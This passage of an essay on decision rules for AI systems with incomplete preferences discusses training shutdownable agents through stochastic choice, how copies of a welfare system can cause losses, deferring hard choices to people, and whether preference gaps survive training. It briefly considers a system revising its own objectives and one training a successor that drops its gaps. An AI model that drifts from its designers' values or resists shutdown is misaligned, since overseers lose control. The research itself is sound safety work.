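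*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman et al., 2024) proposes training such agents with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length. In a simplified version, an agent earns 1 for collecting every coin that its chosen length allows, but only 0.9 if it chooses the same length a second time. Choosing the same length twice therefore earns 1.9, and choosing two different lengths earns 2. An agent that can't remember its first choice does best by choosing each length half the time, which earns 1.95 on average. Adding coins to the longer course would not change these rewards, so the agent should still choose each length half the time. It would therefore behave as if it had a gap between the lengths and not a tie, which a small improvement would break.

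Thornley and colleagues evaluate agents for usefulness, meaning how well they pursue their goals given each trajectory length, and for neutrality, which is highest when an agent is equally likely to bring about every possible length (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026). Earlier tests used simple agents moving around grids, and *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to neural networks. An early version of that paper reported scores of 0.74 for usefulness and 0.75 to 0.77 for neutrality on unseen grid tasks, and 1.00 on both for two language models.

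On 7 October 2026, the researchers updated their summary of *Towards shutdownable agents* because the order of the options had partly driven some of the language-model results. This matters for any test of gaps that relies on random choice, because a model that always picks the first option will seem to choose at random if the order varies, whether or not it has a preference. The researchers repeated the experiments with Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b, shuffling the options and letting the models reason before answering. They report that the trained models were still neutral and useful in new situations. The agents on grids were 11% or 17% more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm.

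These experiments show that training can make an agent choose at random between options of different kinds while still preferring better options within each kind. However, the designers created this gap deliberately, and it concerns length. Training also still maximises a single number and does not give the agent several value functions. A developer could use a similar reward to make an agent choose unpredictably between very happy lives and very accomplished ones. But to apply maximality or E-admissibility to compromises such as C and D, the agent would also need to score each life on both measures.

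## Which rule suits an AI system that acts for people's welfare

Even if developers build a system that can score each life on every admissible measure, they still have to choose a decision rule for it. Some faults in a rule hardly matter when one donor is choosing between two charities, but would matter a great deal in a system that finds options nobody has thought of, runs as thousands of copies and acts for millions of people.

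### Options that are extreme on one measure

Suppose a person has life C, which scores 4 for happiness and 4 for accomplishment. The system discovers a treatment that would change her scores to 1,000 and −1,000, making her ecstatic but wrecking everything she has worked for. The resulting life is best on the happiness function, so maximality and E-admissibility both permit the system to give her the treatment.

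A longer menu makes matters worse. Suppose the system can exchange points of one measure for equally many points of the other, up to 1,000 points in either direction from C. Maximality permits every exchange, and a system that chose among them at random would move her scores by more than 10 points 99% of the time. If only the two original functions are admissible, E-admissibility permits only the two ends of the range, where she scores 1,004 on one measure and −996 on the other. It forbids leaving her with C. Levi's two steps also force an extreme, because the first step eliminates C. Averaging picks one of the ends too, unless the weights are exactly equal.

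Maximin and minimax regret both keep C on both menus. When the treatment is the only alternative, minimax regret favors C by a small margin, since the greatest regret is 996 for C and 1,004 for the treatment. If the treatment lowered her accomplishment by 984 points instead of 1,004, minimax regret would require the treatment. Minimax regret counts a forgone gain as heavily as a loss, so an enormous gain on one measure can justify a loss almost as large on the other.

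The ranking that averaging gives depends on the weights. The treatment scores 2,000*w* − 1,000 at a weight of *w* on happiness, so it beats C if and only if *w* is above 0.502. At equal weights it scores 0 against C's 4, and at a weight of 0.51 it scores 20 against 4. A designer choosing between 0.5 and 0.51 would see little difference in ordinary cases, since A scores 5.1 and B 4.9 at the higher weight. The designer could easily overlook the effect on extreme cases.

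If the functions are weighted averages, the hard choice between A and B almost disappears once we reply that the treatment is plainly worse than C and that no function ranking it higher is admissible. This judgement rules out every weight above 0.502, and the same judgement about a life that scores −1,000 and 1,000 rules out every weight below 0.498. In the range that remains, improving A by slightly more than 0.04 points makes it determinately better than B.

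To keep both the hard choice and the judgement about extremes, designers need functions that are not weighted averages. For example, each function could count its own measure in full and subtract two points for every point by which the other measure falls below zero. The treatment then scores −1,000 on both functions and C scores 4 on both, while the comparisons among the five lives stay the same. But this penalty would still permit a life that scores 1,000 and −400. Designers would have to make the penalty steep enough for options they haven't imagined, or set a floor and let no gain make up for falling below it.

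### Copies that do not know what the others have done

Suppose one copy of a system finds a person with life A+ and swaps it for B. Another copy finds her with B, doesn't know she had A+, and swaps B for A. Maximality and E-admissibility permit each swap, yet she has lost a point on both measures. Now suppose copies do this for a million people and accept each permitted swap half the time. About 250,000 people end up with A, and the totals are about 8 million points of happiness and 3 million of accomplishment. If the copies had moved a quarter of the people to B and stopped there, the totals would have been 8.25 million and 3.25 million. The guardian who tossed a coin at each offer had this shortfall only in expected value, but over a million people it is almost certain to occur.

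Minimax regret prevents this particular loss but can require others. Add a third measure, such as how far the person gets what she wants, and start her at 10 on all three. Three copies each receive one offer:

| Life | Happiness | Accomplishment | Getting what she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After the first swap | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| After the second swap | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| After the third swap | 9 | 9 | 9 |

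At each offer, the greatest regret is 3 for refusing and 2 for accepting, so the rule requires all three swaps, whereas maximality would only have permitted them.

Losses can also be spread over several people. Suppose one copy moves one person from A to a life that scores −1 and 9, and another copy moves a second person from B to a life that scores 9 and −1. Neither person is determinately worse off, but their combined scores fall from 10 and 10 to 8 and 8. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether it makes sense to add different people's scores. If the two people had made these choices for themselves, few would object.

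A shared record would let each copy apply the scoreboard or dynamic strong maximality. The second copy would see that the person had given up A+ and would refuse to give her A. The record has to list the options that earlier copies turned down as well as those they chose, and every copy has to read it before acting. It doesn't help copies that act at the same moment. Each may refuse one of two changes that together would have benefited her, as in the welfare version of Elga's bets. It also doesn't help a copy that should accept B because a different copy will later be able to exchange it for A+, which requires a shared forecast.

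The record also has drawbacks. It would hold a detailed history of what each person might have had, which many people would not want anyone to keep. A choice made years ago could rule out an option that is now as good for the person as any other, so somebody would have to decide when entries expire. The system would also differ in how it treats people who have the same lives and offers, as dynamic strong maximality did with the two guardians who held B.

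Developers could instead draw a random weight for each person and give it to every copy that serves that person. This is the guardian's policy of picking a ranking by lot. It still has the drawback that a tiny improvement can settle a hard choice, but it works even if the copies never communicate. The pair could still suffer the loss if the two people had different weights. Using a single weight for everyone would prevent that.

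Some institutions tolerate the same problem. Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that company boards vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences even when every member's preferences are consistent, and that democracies' preferences change when their governments do. Bales infers that the losses are small in practice or that the benefits outweigh them. That inference is weaker for copies of one system, because a board votes to settle disagreements among its members, whereas the copies all apply the same functions and acting separately gives them only speed and privacy.

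### Who should make an arbitrary pick

After a rule has rejected some options, several often remain, and someone still has to choose. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that machines should recognise hard choices, meaning choices between options that are on a par, and that a machine facing one should "halt its processing and await human input". She holds that how the options compare never makes it permissible for a machine to toss a coin between options on a par, but doesn't forbid it when the options are uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate in value.

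Even if hard choices are cases of vagueness, as Broome thinks, a machine can't assume that randomising is harmless. Her argument would seem to allow it to settle such choices by tossing a coin, but when A, B and the compromise D are available, a toss between A and B is determinately worse than D. Williams's version of E-admissibility also forbids Alpha to toss a coin, even when the broker pays him to do it.

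In a 2026 interview with the Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell*, Ruth Chang worried that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts values, and that acting on the distortion at scale becomes misalignment. Suppose a million people are each torn between life A, which would give them 10 units of happiness, and life B, which would give them 10 units of accomplishment. A system that scores B slightly higher gives B to them all, so the totals are 0 for happiness and 10 million for accomplishment. If half the people had chosen each life, the totals would have been 5 million and 5 million, and neither pair of totals is determinately better. The totals therefore don't show what is wrong with giving everyone B. Chang's explanation is that people make themselves who they are by committing to one option. She compares a life that an AI has settled to a life shaped by what one's parents wanted.

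Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees that current systems don't recognise hard choices but thinks Chang's remedy is too general. A system that maximises a weighted sum never finds options unranked. Listing the Pareto front doesn't identify hard choices either, because the front may contain options that are equally good or that nobody would hesitate between. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be on the front, since each is better in some respect. Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights. If they all favour one option, the agent prefers it, and if they disagree, the choice is hard. This rule is the same as determinate betterness, so it passes the small-improvement test. Wang proposes it as a concept and has not tested its feasibility.

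Wang distinguishes three ways a system can respond to a hard choice it has recognised: handing it to a human, picking at random, or changing its own objectives until it has a preference. Handing over every hard choice would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and create a safety hazard. Random picks are quick and easy, and Wang thinks they are fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but not for a decision like that of Sartre's student. A system that revised its own objectives might be easier to hold accountable for its choices, if AI systems can be accountable at all, but its objectives would be harder to track and might drift away from people's. Wang doesn't reach a verdict on this third response, and the risk seems hard to justify when the system can ask a human instead.

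Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* argues that the structure of a choice and the values involved determine whether people may delegate it, not the size of the stakes. This view can be combined with one that gives weight to the stakes, because structure determines whether there is anything to settle arbitrarily, and the stakes determine how much effort is worth making to let the right person settle it.

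### Asking, and what the rules imply about it

If only one person's life is at issue and there is time, asking her seems obviously right, but E-admissibility may forbid it. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to her picking A and her picking B. Asking her is then worth 5 on each function, whereas giving A is worth 10 on happiness and giving B is worth 10 on accomplishment. If only the original functions are admissible, E-admissibility forbids asking, just as it forbids the coin toss. If the averages are admissible too, asking ties with A and B at equal weights, so the rule permits it unless answering makes her at all worse off. Maximality permits asking unless answering makes her worse off by more than five points.

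Asking her would be easier to justify if she knew something the system didn't, such as how much she dislikes office work, but in a truly hard choice she has no such information. Asking still lets her decide, which a rule that scores only the resulting lives doesn't count. Designers who think she is entitled to decide can separately require the system to ask, or they can count deciding for oneself as part of well-being. If they count it, any net benefit from being asked makes asking the best option when the weights are equal, so E-admissibility with averages permits it.

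The way a system asks also matters. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an "assistance game", in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what that utility is. The robot can act, do nothing or defer to the person. They argue that it will always defer to a fully rational person, but that if it forces a person to choose between incomparable options, she may answer differently on different days and so look less than rational.

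Assuming that people's preferences are complete could lead a system to stop asking when it should ask. Suppose it has learned from forced choices that B is one point better than A, and it finds that a user picks each half the time. It would then estimate that letting her choose yields half a point less, on average, than giving her B without asking. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers must drop the assumption.

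She would then need a way to answer that neither option is better. Wang doubts that large numbers of people could distinguish this from being unsure or indifferent. The system could avoid these terms by asking, for example, whether she would still be torn if one option were slightly better. It should also be careful about what it infers from her eventual choice. Thoma argues that when people settle such a choice arbitrarily, their underlying desires may remain as vague as before, so their welfare may still be indeterminate. If she chose A, the system would have good reason to give it to her, but her choice would be a poor reason to give A to the next person.

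Instead of asking, a system can report that neither option is better and explain how they differ. Wang describes researchers who did something like this with rules for sharing donated livers. They simulated hundreds of policies that traded off deaths, regional fairness and transport distance, discarded the dominated ones, and left the choice among the rest to the policy community. This approach suits decisions that affect many people at once, because patients who would gain from different policies cannot each have the final say. Thoma similarly argues that economists who settle indeterminate welfare on the public's behalf tend to bring in their own values, such as a preference for health, and should do so openly and under democratic control.

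A report doesn't by itself bring about either option. If nobody acts on it, the outcome is the same as it would have been without it, so a system that reports also needs a default option.

### Keeping things as they are

A natural default is to change a person's situation only for something determinately better, as the cautious guardian did. Under this rule the system refuses to replace C with the extreme treatment, and its copies can't take anyone from A+ to A. The copies don't need a shared record, since each compares only what the person has with what it could give her. Because no swap lowers anyone's score on any function, the totals across people can't fall either. The rule would still allow some help. Thoma notes that welfare measures that leave some comparisons open justify fewer interventions, but still justify clear cases such as some defaults for pension plans.

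The same caution can trap people, as it did in the sweetening pump. Someone who already has the extreme life keeps it because C is not determinately better, so whoever controls the starting point also controls much of the outcome.

The rule becomes unclear when leaving a person alone would change her life. Suppose the contract that gives her life A expires tonight, and without it she will have B. A system told to "keep her present life" would renew the contract, while one told to "do nothing" would let it lapse. Neither A nor B is determinately better, so the designer who chose one of these wordings has already made the arbitrary pick. The borderline patient raises the same problem, since withholding treatment is neither determinately better nor determinately worse than the excellent treatment. Sometimes there is no state to preserve. A self-driving car has to follow some trajectory at every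 moment, and each one distributes risk differently. Leaving a donated liver unused is worse than any reasonable allocation, so a rule of doing nothing doesn't help the system choose among the reasonable ones.

In such cases it seems reasonable to prefer the default that keeps more options open for the person. If she can still move from A to B next week but couldn't move back, the system should renew the contract tonight and ask her tomorrow. It should renew because she should be the one to decide whether to give up A, and renewing doesn't imply that A is better for her.

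### Whether the gaps would last

Designers might build a system with gaps in its preferences and later find that training had filled them. Thornley disputes the argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility because it will avoid sure losses. Bales examines a version of this argument and finds that it fails for one axiom, continuity. Continuity implies that if someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, a gamble with a high enough chance of X and a small enough chance of Z is better than Y. No known money pump works against people who violate continuity. At worst, they will pay a penny to remove a risk whether it is 10% or 0.01%.

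This matters for a designer who wants an absolute requirement, such as never settling a serious hard choice without asking. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority, and a designer could give asking the same priority. The system would then violate continuity, and it might use a lot of resources to remove a tiny chance of failing to ask.

Bales suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to predict how AI will behave, though he leaves the matter open and notes that Thornley disagrees. But he doubts that advanced systems will avoid all exploitable preferences. Avoiding such preferences helps only against losses that are likely to occur, and someone who wants to take advantage of a system can usually lie to it or threaten it instead. Making preferences consistent takes effort that developers could spend on other abilities,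 and exact expected-utility reasoning is computationally intractable when an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world. He expects at most some pressure towards consistency in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk.

A widely used welfare system faces more of this pressure than most. Many landlords and employers would deal with it often enough to learn its gaps, and it would handle so many offers that losing sequences would also arise by accident. If developers keep the version with the best results, one that settles each offer by coin toss and produces 8 million and 3 million points loses to one that produces 8.25 million and 3.25 million. The better version might have gaps and a shared record, or it might assign each person a complete ranking at the start. The results don't favour either design, but the complete ranking is easier to run because the copies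 don't need to consult one another. So the pressure comes less from money pumps themselves than from the coordination needed to avoid them while keeping the gaps.

A system with gaps may also have little reason to resist losing them. Bales describes a system with circular preferences that trains a successor without them. The successor will sometimes give something up for a change that the original considers harmful. A system with gaps has a weaker objection to its successor. If the successor ranks A above B, it may give up a point to move someone from B to A, but the original doesn't consider this slightly worse A to be worse than B. People who want the gaps to survive would therefore have to repeat the small-improvement test after training and after each update, and keep the set of value functions where training can't alter it.

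### The rules compared

Maximality permits too much, but it seems the best starting point for a system that acts for others because designers can add restrictions to it, such as steep penalties for extremes, a record for each person and a requirement to ask them. E-admissibility is stricter in the wrong places, since it can forbid leaving someone with a modest life and can forbid asking her. Rules that force an answer still involve an arbitrary pick, but it is hidden in the choice of weights, units or zero points.

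In the table, P marks an entry that follows from a rule's definition, the arithmetic above or a published theorem, and J marks a judgement. The third column concerns copies that receive one offer at a time and could move a person from A+ to B and then to A.

| Rule | Extreme treatment instead of C | Loss through several copies | Who settles a hard choice | Pressure towards completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
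| Maximality | permits it (P) | permits it (P) | the person, if the system asks (J) | strong without a shared record (J) |
| E-admissibility | permits it; can require an extreme on a longer menu (P) | permits it (P) | the person, but the rule can forbid asking (P) | strong without a shared record (J) |
| Averaging | requires it at weights on happiness above 0.502, forbids it below (P) | prevents it if copies share weights (P) | whoever sets the weights (J) | none, as it ranks everything (P) |
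| Maximin | forbids it (P) | prevents it (P) | whoever sets the units and zero points (J) | none, as it ranks everything (P) |
| Minimax regret | forbids it, but would require a slightly less costly one (P) | prevents it, but can require a sure loss with three measures (P) | whoever sets the units (J) | some, as its ranking changes with the menu (J) |
| Levi's two steps | forbids it; can require an extreme on a longer menu (P) | prevents it (P) | whoever sets the units and zero points (J) | some, as its ranking changes with the menu (J) |
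| Maximality with a shared record | permits it (P) | prevents it if every copy reads the record first (P) | the person, within limits set by earlier choices (J) | weaker, but the record is costly (J) |
| Change only for something determinately better | forbids it if she has C; keeps it if she already has it (P) | prevents it (P) | whoever defines the starting point (J) | some, because it misses gains (J) |
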